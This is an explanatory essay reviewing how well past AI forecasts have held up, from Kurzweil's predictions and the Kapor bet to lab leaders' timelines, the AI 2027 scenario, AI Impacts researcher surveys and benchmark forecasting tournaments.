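Stuart Armstrong organised an independent check of Ray Kurzweil's predictions for 2009, which he describes in *Assessing Kurzweil*. He divided the predictions into 172 statements, and nine volunteers rated them in random order on a five-point scale from true to false. One volunteer rated all 172, and together they made 531 assessments. Volunteers on the website Youtopia made a separate assessment, which was less rigorous because it wasn't randomised. Armstrong later repeated the exercise for 2019 with 105 statements and 34 volunteers, who made 3,078 assessments. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions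 for 2019?* gives the results.

| Target year and assessor | True or mostly true | Partly true or undecided | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, Kurzweil | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| 2009, nine volunteers | 42% | 11% | 46% |
| 2009, Youtopia | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| 2019, 34 volunteers | 24% | 10% | 67% |

The volunteers' percentages are shares of all their assessments, so statements that more people rated count for more. Averaging by volunteer instead barely changed the 42%.

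One reason for the gap is that Kurzweil interpreted his own predictions very generously. He marked as correct his prediction that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery, and his evidence included a jacket with many pockets for gadgets. He also marked "most portable computers do not have keyboards" correct by counting music players and cameras as computers. Few readers in 1999 would have understood either prediction that way.

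He was also generous about dates, counting a prediction as "essentially correct" if he expected it to come true within a year or two. He argued that his critics had said "never" or "not for centuries", not "a few years later". This is a fair point about who was closer, but it makes a forecast for 2009 vaguer after the fact. Armstrong's volunteers also made some allowance, counting a statement as true if it was true by 2011.

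The score also depends on how one divides the text into predictions. Kurzweil predicted that long-distance roads would be intelligent but that local roads would still be conventional. This is a miss if counted as one prediction, or a miss and a hit if counted as two, though the hit is not an impressive one. One reader who required every part of a prediction to be right put Kurzweil's score at 10 to 20%. The programmer Dan Luu found an accuracy of 7% for a list of Kurzweil's predictions on Wikipedia, and The New Atlantis reports that Alex Knapp of *Forbes* also judged most of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 wrong.

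Other futurists who grade their own forecasts get results closer to Kurzweil's. *More on technological forecasting accuracy* accepts Kurzweil's scoring as essentially sound and reports that 66% of its author's own forecasts were correct and another 22% essentially correct. Forecasters may not be reliable judges of their own accuracy.

Armstrong and colleagues consider 42% impressive because very few random guesses about 2009 would have been as specific as Kurzweil's predictions, even though a coin toss gets half of all yes-or-no questions right. Nobody has measured how well another informed person would have done in 1999. Armstrong and colleagues are much less impressed by Kurzweil's self-assessment, which suggests that he doesn't learn from his mistakes, and they recommend paying more attention to his trends than to his personal judgement.

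His results for 2019 were worse. Five statements, all about virtual reality or long-distance touch, were judged false by every assessor who rated them. The two best-rated statements were that an underclass would still exist and that privacy would remain a problem despite strong encryption. According to one reader, his predictions that most teaching and most meetings would be remote were false in 2019 but came true in 2020 because of the pandemic.

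### The bet on 2029

In 2002 Mitchell Kapor, founder of the software company Lotus, bet Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The total stake of $20,000 goes to a charity of the winner's choice. Kapor argued that human intelligence depends on having a body and emotions, and that much of what people know from experience isn't written down, so a machine couldn't fake it for long.

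The rules are much stricter than in the tests that language models have passed. Three judges each spend two hours in text conversation with the computer and two hours with each of three people. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank all four participants by how human they seem, and the computer's median rank must be at least as good as that of two of the three people.

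The bet is still open. GPT-5 won 59% of its games in Jones and Bergen's 15-minute version, which improves Kurzweil's chances, but an expert with eight times as long could ask about far more than an online worker would. In Kurzweil's film *The Singularity Is Near*, a computer fails the test in 2029 and passes in 2033. He writes that if this happened, Kapor would win the money but his own vision would be "essentially correct". He would have a point, since four years is a small error for a forecast made 30 years ahead.

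### Sceptics' forecasts

Sceptics also make predictions, though fewer of them have dates. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked AI in *Alchemy and AI*, a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation. He expected the field's early successes to stall because computers couldn't handle ambiguity and context, and he noted that they still couldn't play even amateur chess. Many readers took this to mean that computers never would. The program Mac Hack beat Dreyfus at chess in 1967, and Deep Blue beat Kasparov 30 years later.

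Dreyfus later said he had described only the programs of 1965. Armstrong and colleagues aren't persuaded, because he also wrote that computers might be near the limit of what they could do and that progress would need non-digital machines. But they credit him with being right about the next few decades, and for the right reasons, even though he was an outsider whom AI researchers had little cause to believe. He went wrong mainly by treating the difficulties of the time, which he explained well, as a permanent limit.

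The forecasts of the roboticist Rodney Brooks are much easier to check. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions running to 2050, and he began scoring them annually in *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01*. He labels each event "no earlier than" a date, "by" a date, or not in his lifetime, meaning not before 2050. He predicted that between 2023 and 2027 people would agree on AI's next big thing beyond deep learning, and he later decided that language models had fulfilled this in 2023. That score is generous, because language models are a form of deep learning.

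"No earlier than" forecasts tend to do well because most new things take longer than their promoters say. Luu gives the economist Bryan Caplan a 100% record and attributes it mostly to conservative predictions and betting against other people's bold ones. This strategy has worked less well for AI. In January 2023, after ChatGPT got a D on one of his exams, Caplan bet that no AI would get A's on five out of six of his exams by January 2029. GPT-4 got an A on the same exam two months later, in March 2023. That didn't settle the bet, but it was the main evidence against him.

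Yann LeCun made a similar mistake in a January 2022 podcast, when he said that even a future "GPT-5000", trained only on text, would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. GPT-4 could answer a question about this 14 months later. Text turned out to cover LeCun's example, but his wider argument, that text is a poor way to learn about the physical world, may still be right.

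Late in 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Paul Christiano disagreed about how likely an AI was to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky put the chance at 16% or more. Christiano, who expected smoother progress, put it at 8%, and gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem. Two AI systems reached the gold standard in July 2025, but neither solved the hardest problem. The gold results surprised both men, but Christiano more, with a squared error of 0.85 compared with at most 0.71 for Yudkowsky. Christiano's squared error on the hardest problem was 0.0016.

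Gary Marcus has made both vague and checkable forecasts. His article "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" came out in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT. Its forecast had no deadline or measure, so he can still maintain that unreliability is the wall. His 2025 forecast, recorded in *2025 in AI predictions*, was better. He predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks in his bet with Brundage by the end of that year, and he was almost certainly right.

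### Dates from the heads of AI laboratories

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, wrote around the end of 2011 that he was leaving his forecast for human-level AI unchanged, with a mean of 2028 and a most likely year of 2025. In 2023 he still put the chance of reaching it by 2028 at 50%. He had read Kurzweil's 1999 book and reasoned that fast growth in computing and data would lead researchers to find algorithms that could use both.

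Legg described his forecast as a log-normal distribution, a curve with a long tail of late dates. Counting from the end of 2011, his mean and most likely year imply a little under a 50% chance of human-level AI by the end of 2026, so its absence by then would be only weak evidence against the forecast. The forecast already deserves some credit, because most people in 2011 would have found 2028 absurdly early, and serious people in 2026 argue about whether it was too late a guess.

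Dario Amodei made much shorter-term forecasts. In March 2025 he said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within 12. That October he said the 90% figure was true at Anthropic and at some of the companies it worked with. He hadn't specified whose code he meant, but most listeners surely thought he meant code written by programmers in general, and on that reading both forecasts failed.

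Anthropic also told the US government in March 2025 that it expected powerful AI, with abilities like a Nobel laureate's in most fields, by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tries to make this prediction precise enough to check and puts the chance of it coming true at about 6%. The post gives Anthropic some credit for predicting anything, but says it would have been better to forecast intermediate steps too, since without them nobody could tell in 2025 whether the prediction was on track.

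Sam Altman tends to hedge his forecasts. In January 2025 he wrote that the first AI agents "may" join the workforce that year and materially change what companies produce. He was partly right, since coding agents spread quickly but agents for everyday errands found few users. In June 2025 he wrote that 2026 would probably bring systems that could work out new insights. The mathematical results of autumn 2026 support this, even if some of OpenAI's claims turn out to be flawed. In his best-known forecast, from September 2024, he wrote more vaguely that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. If that means 2,000 to 3,000 days, that would put it between early 2030 and late 2032, though the phrase could also mean 4,000 days.

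### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a detailed story about the following years by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors. In it, AI takes over programming at a leading company early in 2027, speeds up AI research, and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. Readers took it seriously partly because of a 2021 post in which Kokotajlo had forecast the years up to 2026. *Introducing AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by Scott Alexander, who also co-wrote *AI 2027*, says that Kokotajlo got nearly everything right. Among the exceptions, AI beat people at the board game *Diplomacy* in 2022, three years earlier than he predicted, and AI propaganda had less effect than he expected.

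The AI 2027 scenario isn't exactly a forecast. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, one of its co-authors, says that its timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, and that adding detail makes any story less likely to come true as a whole. But the details also make it possible to check the scenario against events.

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo reported in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable predictions was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The world had made about 65% of the progress that the scenario predicted for the same period, which is different from 65% of the predictions coming true.

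| | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on a programming benchmark, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The benchmark stood at 72% when the scenario began, so the scenario called for a rise of 13 points. The actual rise was 2.5 points, or 19% of the predicted pace. Revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within each category of prediction and then across categories, which gave results from 58% to 66%. Averaging the 15 individual predictions would have given 75%, but seven of them concerned computing power, and Lifland and Kokotajlo didn't want that subject to dominate.

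Some of the low marks reflect mistakes about the state of AI when the scenario was written. The scenario got only 17% for "uplift", the amount by which AI speeds up AI research. After it came out, METR published a trial in which experienced programmers took longer with AI tools than without them. The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's organisation, says its original uplift estimate for early 2025 was too high. Its new estimate for late 2025 was about the same as the old one for early 2025, so it measured hardly any progress. Another mark depends on which version of the forecast is used. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of the scenario's underlying model, but at 0.66 times the pace of a graph the team had published that contained an error.

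At 65% of the forecast pace, the 21 months from April 2025 to the start of 2027 become 32, and the 33 months to the end of 2027 become 51. The rise to superintelligence would then run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in computing and staff to slow, so they moved the rise to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. They later raised their estimate of the pace to "more like 75%" and then to 70 to 90%. Adjusted for pace alone, the rise would start in March 2027 at 90% and in October 2027 at 70%.

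The team graded itself, but it is mildly reassuring that in February it published the lower number instead of the more flattering 75% average. Independent grading is scarce. An article at Second Thoughts discusses the scenario's record but uses the team's own scores, and a team member corrected its reading of them in the comments. Outsiders have found the same pattern in their own forecasts. Planned Obsolescence's predictions for 2025 were somewhat too optimistic about benchmark scores and much too pessimistic about revenues.

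Even a perfect grade for 2025 would do little to confirm the scenario's main claim. The scenario describes fairly ordinary progress in 2025, and its dramatic part depends on AI speeding up AI research in 2027. Someone who expects no such acceleration could have predicted much the same 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo doubted that it would be clear even by the end of 2026 whether the takeoff would begin in 2027.

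### Common errors and famous misses

Many of these forecasters extended a trend beyond what it measured. Simon extrapolated from logic to all human work, and Kurzweil from faster chips to virtual reality that people would want to use. Luu adds that Kurzweil also exaggerated some trends. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year per year, when the figure was about 0.2 in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. From this he predicted that within ten years it would rise by more than a year every year, so that people's remaining life expectancy would stop shrinking. By 2016 he had moved the date from 2011 to 2029.

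Sceptics often made the opposite mistake of treating a present weakness as a lasting one. Both groups were overconfident and tended to reinterpret their forecasts later. Luu found that the better forecasters knew their subject in depth and studied their past errors. However, he picked those forecasters from memory, so he may have remembered the ones who fit this pattern.

Selection skews the whole record, because people repeat forecasts that were spectacularly wrong or surprisingly right. Minsky's forecast of three to eight years is much better known than Good's careful "more probable than not". Many articles cite Alan Turing's 1950 forecast about the year 2000, but hardly anyone quotes his statement in a BBC discussion two years later that a machine would need at least 100 years to stand a chance in his test with no questions barred. Kokotajlo's 2021 post became well known because it did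 well, and nobody has collected the posts from that year that did badly.

*2025 in AI predictions* is useful because it includes forecasts that would otherwise be forgotten. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's "o-series" models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did, so his forecast had a squared error of 0.36. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof about eight months after his deadline, so a reader who knew only that he had missed would have overestimated how far away such a result was.

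## Surveys, forecasting panels and crowds, compared with events

Researchers can reduce the bias towards memorable forecasts by collecting every prediction they can find, or by asking a whole profession the same question.

### A collection of published predictions

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analysed 257 predictions about AI that two researchers had gathered from writings since 1950. Ninety-five of them indicated when machines would match people's mental abilities. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the midpoint of a range or the year to which someone gave a 50% probability. If a prediction was about a machine somewhat below or above human level, he used its date unchanged.

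The dates varied widely, and gaps of 50 years between them were common. Still, 34 of the 95 predictions put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, including 21 of the 62 that Armstrong and Sotala attributed to experts and 13 of the other 33. The 15 predictions that had already failed gave much the same waiting times as the rest. A common explanation for the cluster is that a date about 20 years away is close enough to make the subject exciting but too far away to embarrass the forecaster during their career. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for another popular theory, that people predict AI for the end of their own lives, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

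Armstrong and Sotala (2012) concluded that experts predict AI no better than anyone else, but they had misread their own spreadsheet. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the spreadsheet had no column for experts. The column they used recorded the method behind each prediction, and one method was "expert authority". An AI researcher who gave a calculation instead of relying on intuition therefore counted as a non-expert. Kurzweil, Moravec and I. J. Good each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was a mistake, and Armstrong recounted the predictions by occupation.

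| Group | AI 10 to 25 years ahead | AI more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ, although some are very small. People who work on general AI expect it soonest, but the table can't show whether they know more about it or chose the work because they already believed it was near.

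Grace's organisation, AI Impacts, also cleaned the data by removing duplicates, survey results entered as one person's prediction, and entries collected in a biased way, which left 65 predictions. According to AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, most of these were made within 20 years of one another. They therefore can't show that AI is *always* 20 years away, which would require many predictions from several different decades.

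Only six predictions in the cleaned set date from before 1980. All six expected AI in less than 30 years, which is the median wait in the whole set. If each prediction had an even chance of falling below the median, the chance that all six would is one in 64. But this may only reflect which people chose to speak in public. A survey from the early 1970s by the British AI researcher Donald Michie covered about ten times as many people, and most of them did not expect human-level AI by 2014. Armstrong and Sotala had counted the whole survey as one prediction. AI Impacts estimates that surveys give dates about a decade later than public statements by similar people.

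### What AI researchers expect

AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences four times, with nearly identical questions. The main question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". AI Impacts tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. It combines their answers into one probability curve and reports the year in which the curve reaches 50%. It also asks separately when machines could do every occupation.

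| Survey | Respondents | HLMI | All occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| Summer 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* describes the 2022 forecast as about eight years shorter than the 2016 forecast, because the expected wait had fallen from 45 years to 37. Six years had passed between the surveys, so the forecast date had moved only two years earlier. It then moved another 12 years earlier in the 14 months to October 2023, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. This is a strong hint that many researchers had not expected such systems so soon, although AI Impacts had also widened the survey from two conferences to six publication venues, which may account for some of the change.

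The forecasts are also much more uncertain than the 50% year alone suggests. In the 2023 survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the combined forecast gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027, 20 years before the 50% year of 2047.

AI Impacts published the latest survey in September 2026, 21 months after collecting the answers. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts invited 19,874 people and received 2,052 responses, a rate of 10%. The rate was 21% in 2016 and 17% in 2022. After AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake, 1,580 respondents remained.

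It isn't clear whether the sample is biased towards earlier or later dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, warns that surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about AI's potential. But the survey paper says its sample probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these venues. People at those companies tend to give earlier dates than academics, at least in public.

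### Why the wording matters so much

In the latest survey, the answers to the two questions were 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for machines that could do every occupation, a gap of 56 years. But a machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every job made up of those tasks, so the second date should be no later than the first. Slow adoption by employers doesn't explain the gap, because the second question is only about when such machines could be built.

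According to the survey paper, the reason for the gap is unclear. One likely cause is that the question about all occupations comes after questions about particular jobs. Someone who has just thought about a surgeon's work has specific difficulties in mind, while "every task" is abstract, which makes its difficulties easier to overlook.

Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, suggests that many respondents had no settled opinion. They had spent their careers on narrower problems, such as programs that recognise images, and made up an answer when the survey arrived. The 2016 survey contains a smaller example of this. When asked in which year AI would have a 50% chance of passing a certain image recognition test, researchers said 2020, but when asked how likely it was to pass by 2026, they also said 50%.

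So neither 2042 nor 2098 should be treated as the profession's considered view. The direction of change is more informative, because the questions were worded the same way each time and both dates have moved earlier in each survey since 2022.

HLMI is also a much stricter standard than "smarter than any human" usually suggests, because a machine would have to match the composite expert at every task, including physical ones, and be cheaper. A researcher could, without contradiction, expect AI to surpass each individual's overall ability in 2028 but not expect HLMI until 2042.

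A small survey from October 2026 used an easier definition, a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% of the 103 researchers thought such AI already existed, and another 43.7% expected it within five years. But 52.4% said that reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough. These percentages add up to about 118%, so at least 18% of the researchers must have said both that such AI exists or will arrive within five years and that it requires a breakthrough. They may expect the breakthrough soon, but some of them may not have compared their two answers.

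### The milestones of 2016

The first AI Impacts survey also asked about 32 specific achievements, and many of the forecast dates have now passed. Alexander checked the forecasts in 2023. The table shows some of these 2016 forecasts, along with researchers' answers to the same questions in 2022. The last two results came after his check.

| Milestone | 2016 forecast | 2022 forecast | What happened |
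|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write a history essay for high school | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Explain its moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Beat the best players of *Angry Birds* | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | 2021 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |
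| Match the top competitors in the Putnam | 2051 | 2027 | 2025 |
| Prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal | 2066 | 2037 | Arguably 2026 |

The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in November 2025 that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the previous year's Putnam exam, on which the best student had scored 90. This is weaker evidence than a score from a live contest, because the questions had been public for almost a year. The autumn 2026 proofs are hard enough for the last milestone, but the milestone's full wording also requires AI to come up with the theorems, and people chose many of the problems.

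In his 2023 check, Alexander found that the 2016 researchers had predicted six milestones too early and another six too late. Only one result, for *Angry Birds*, fell outside the range they had been 90% sure of. Later results in mathematics make this record less impressive. The researchers expected computers to fold laundry about 30 years before they matched the best students at the Putnam, but computers matched the students first. The researchers were roughly right on average because they overestimated progress on some tasks and badly underestimated it on others.

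The 2022 forecasts did much worse. By the time of Alexander's check in 2023, nine of the 32 milestones had been reached, eight of them so early that the researchers had given them less than a 10% chance of happening by then. Good forecasters would expect about three such surprises among 32 milestones. The fact that all nine came earlier than forecast proves little on its own, because no forecast was for a date before 2024, so any milestone reached by then had to be early.

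Some of the nine milestones had been reached before the survey. AI had beaten top poker players in 2019, yet the researchers surveyed in 2022 expected this to happen in 2027. They may have assumed that a question about the future meant something harder. But ChatGPT, released three months after the survey closed, reached five more milestones that the researchers had expected to take four to ten years.

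Alexander's explanation is that people have a feeling for how many years sound right for an easy or a hard problem, and give roughly the same number whenever someone asks. If an event happens in 2023, a forecast of "about seven years" is right if made in 2016 but six years too late if made in 2022. The data partly fit this explanation, since the typical forecast date moved three years later over the six years between the surveys, whereas a constant wait would have moved it six. Alexander also found almost no correlation (0.1 to 0.2) between the order in which the 2022 researchers expected the milestones and the order in which AI reached them.

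### Forecasts of benchmark scores

Benchmark scores are easier to check than milestones because nobody has to judge whether an essay is good enough. In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict scores on four benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of problems from high-school mathematics competitions. The best model at the time got 6.9% right. When the benchmark's creators tested people on it, a computer science PhD student who wasn't especially fond of mathematics got about 40%, and a three-time olympiad gold medallist got 90%.

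| Date | Forecast for MATH, made in 2021 | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | About 13% | 50.3% |
| June 2023 | 21% | About 70% |
| June 2025 | 52% | – |

AI therefore almost reached the 2025 forecast three years early and outperformed the PhD student. Steinhardt had been surprised in 2021 that forecasters expected so much progress, so his own forecast would have been even further off.

"Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" had reported that scores were rising very slowly as models grew, and that substantial progress would need better algorithms. This was partly right, since the model that scored 50.3% was much larger and had been trained on a lot of mathematical text, but it also wrote out its reasoning and chose the most common of its many answers. The forecasters mostly misjudged how soon researchers would find and combine such methods.

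Hypermind's forecasters also underestimated scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. They expected 57%, and the best model got 68%. The MMLU and MATH results were both far outside the range they considered likely, though this may be partly due to the website. One forecaster, commenting on Steinhardt's review of the results, *AI forecasting one year in*, complained that the site limited how much uncertainty people could express. He thought that without this limit there was a 40% chance that the MMLU result would have fallen inside his range, but that the MATH result would almost certainly still have been outside it. Results on the other two benchmarks, which involved images and video, were less surprising. Progress was slower than forecast on one of them, which tested whether programs could recognise pictures altered to fool them.

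Steinhardt suspected that most AI researchers would have done even worse than the forecasters, but he had no recorded predictions to check this against. He then made his own forecasts for June 2023. *AI forecasting two years in* compares them with forecasts from Hypermind, Metaculus and a tournament that included AI experts, and the experts did fairly well. The comparison isn't quite fair to the Hypermind forecasters, who answered in 2021, before the jump to 50%.

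This fits an argument by Armstrong and Sotala that the spreadsheet error doesn't affect. Psychologists have found that experts judge well mainly when they get quick feedback on their mistakes. Forecasters get such feedback every year if they predict the next year's benchmark scores, but someone who predicts HLMI for 2042 may never get any.

### Experts and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran the tournament between June and October 2022. Some of the 169 participants were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. The others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-term questions had answers. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall.

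The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* explains that both groups expected too little AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to the outcome that occurred. QuALITY is a test with questions about long texts.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
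| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

On the olympiad question, the squared error was 0.84 for the experts and 0.95 for the superforecasters, while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. Superforecasters often do well by assuming that the world will change more slowly than enthusiasts claim. This assumption works on most subjects, but relying on it may have made their forecast worse here.

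The four misses were not independent. Most of these results depended on better reasoning by language models, so anyone who failed to foresee that improvement was likely to be wrong about all four. It would be a mistake to multiply the four probabilities and conclude that the superforecasters faced a one-in-30,000 surprise.

Other evidence is more mixed. Alexander reports an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. Metaculus's forecasts beat a simple statistical rule by 1.25 points across all the questions, but by only 0.88 on the AI questions. AI may be harder to predict, or these particular questions may have been harder. A separate analysis of Metaculus's AI questions found weak evidence that users had expected more progress than occurred. By 2025, some forecasts of benchmark scores were also too high, including those in *AI 2027*.

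The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of experts called LEAP. According to *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, in which AI would write prize-worthy novels, outcompete any human software engineer and compress years of research into days or weeks. The average for slow progress was 28%. A reader objected that the institute had misreported these answers, because it had asked the panel what share of its members would choose each scenario as the best description of 2030, which isn't the same as a probability. Members who all expected 23% of the panel to choose "rapid" could still be certain that most would choose something else.

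In 2026, the institute itself remarked that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert on its panel is substantially underestimating progress.

### Do surprising benchmarks mean surprising intelligence?

There is a reasonable case that experts who keep underestimating benchmark scores are also underestimating general intelligence, and so giving dates for HLMI that are too late. Hypermind's forecasters, the superforecasters and the researchers surveyed in 2022 all made the same kind of error. Scores on different benchmarks also tend to rise together, so a model that does surprisingly well on MATH will probably do surprisingly well on many tests that nobody made forecasts about. And forecasters who were wrong about the next 12 months are no more reliable when asked about the next 20 years.

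One reply is that benchmarks are an unusually favourable sample of tasks. People create them where answers are easy to mark, and developers can then train models for that kind of work. The researchers who made forecasts in 2016 expected too much progress on laundry and *Angry Birds*. A forecaster could therefore be too pessimistic about mathematics and too optimistic about housework, and still give a sensible date for machines that can do everything.

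How much the benchmark errors matter depends on what "human level" means. HLMI requires machines to do *every* task, so it arrives only when they master the last one. For example, a researcher might expect machines to master nine kinds of work by 2035 and a tenth, skilled manual work, by 2042. If machines master the first nine in 2026 instead, the researcher has made nine large errors, but the forecast for HLMI may still be exactly right. If "smarter than any human" refers to an average across tasks, however, each early success raises the machine's average, and it could overtake every individual years before it masters skilled manual work.

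This reply assumes that progress on the first nine kinds of work doesn't help with the tenth. But if AI gets good enough at mathematics and programming to speed up research on robots, it will be able to do the tenth sooner too. The 2022 surveys and tournaments provide little evidence on this, because models then could hardly do any research on their own.

Economic measures give another reason for caution. No country's economy has grown nearly as fast as MATH scores, and the number of American radiologists has risen since Hinton predicted that AI would outperform them. The best agent in the GDPx test succeeded at long professional tasks only 12% of the time. These facts are good evidence that HLMI hasn't arrived, because employers would have a strong reason to use machines that could do all work better and more cheaply than people. They are weaker evidence about how capable the machines are,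 since companies take time to reorganise and people may not want a machine to deliver a diagnosis.

The revenue of leading AI companies grew faster in 2025 than some forecasters expected. The AI Digest, a project that explains AI to the public, asked people to forecast several measures of AI progress for that year, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses the results. One participant expected the companies' combined annualised revenue to rise from about $4.5 billion to $17 billion, and later wrote that she had "completely bombed" the question because it reached about $30.5 billion. She suspected that the starting figure should have been nearer $6.4 billion, but revenue would still have grown almost fivefold in a year. This growth shows that customers found AI worth paying for, but not whether they were using it to replace people or to help their existing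 employees.
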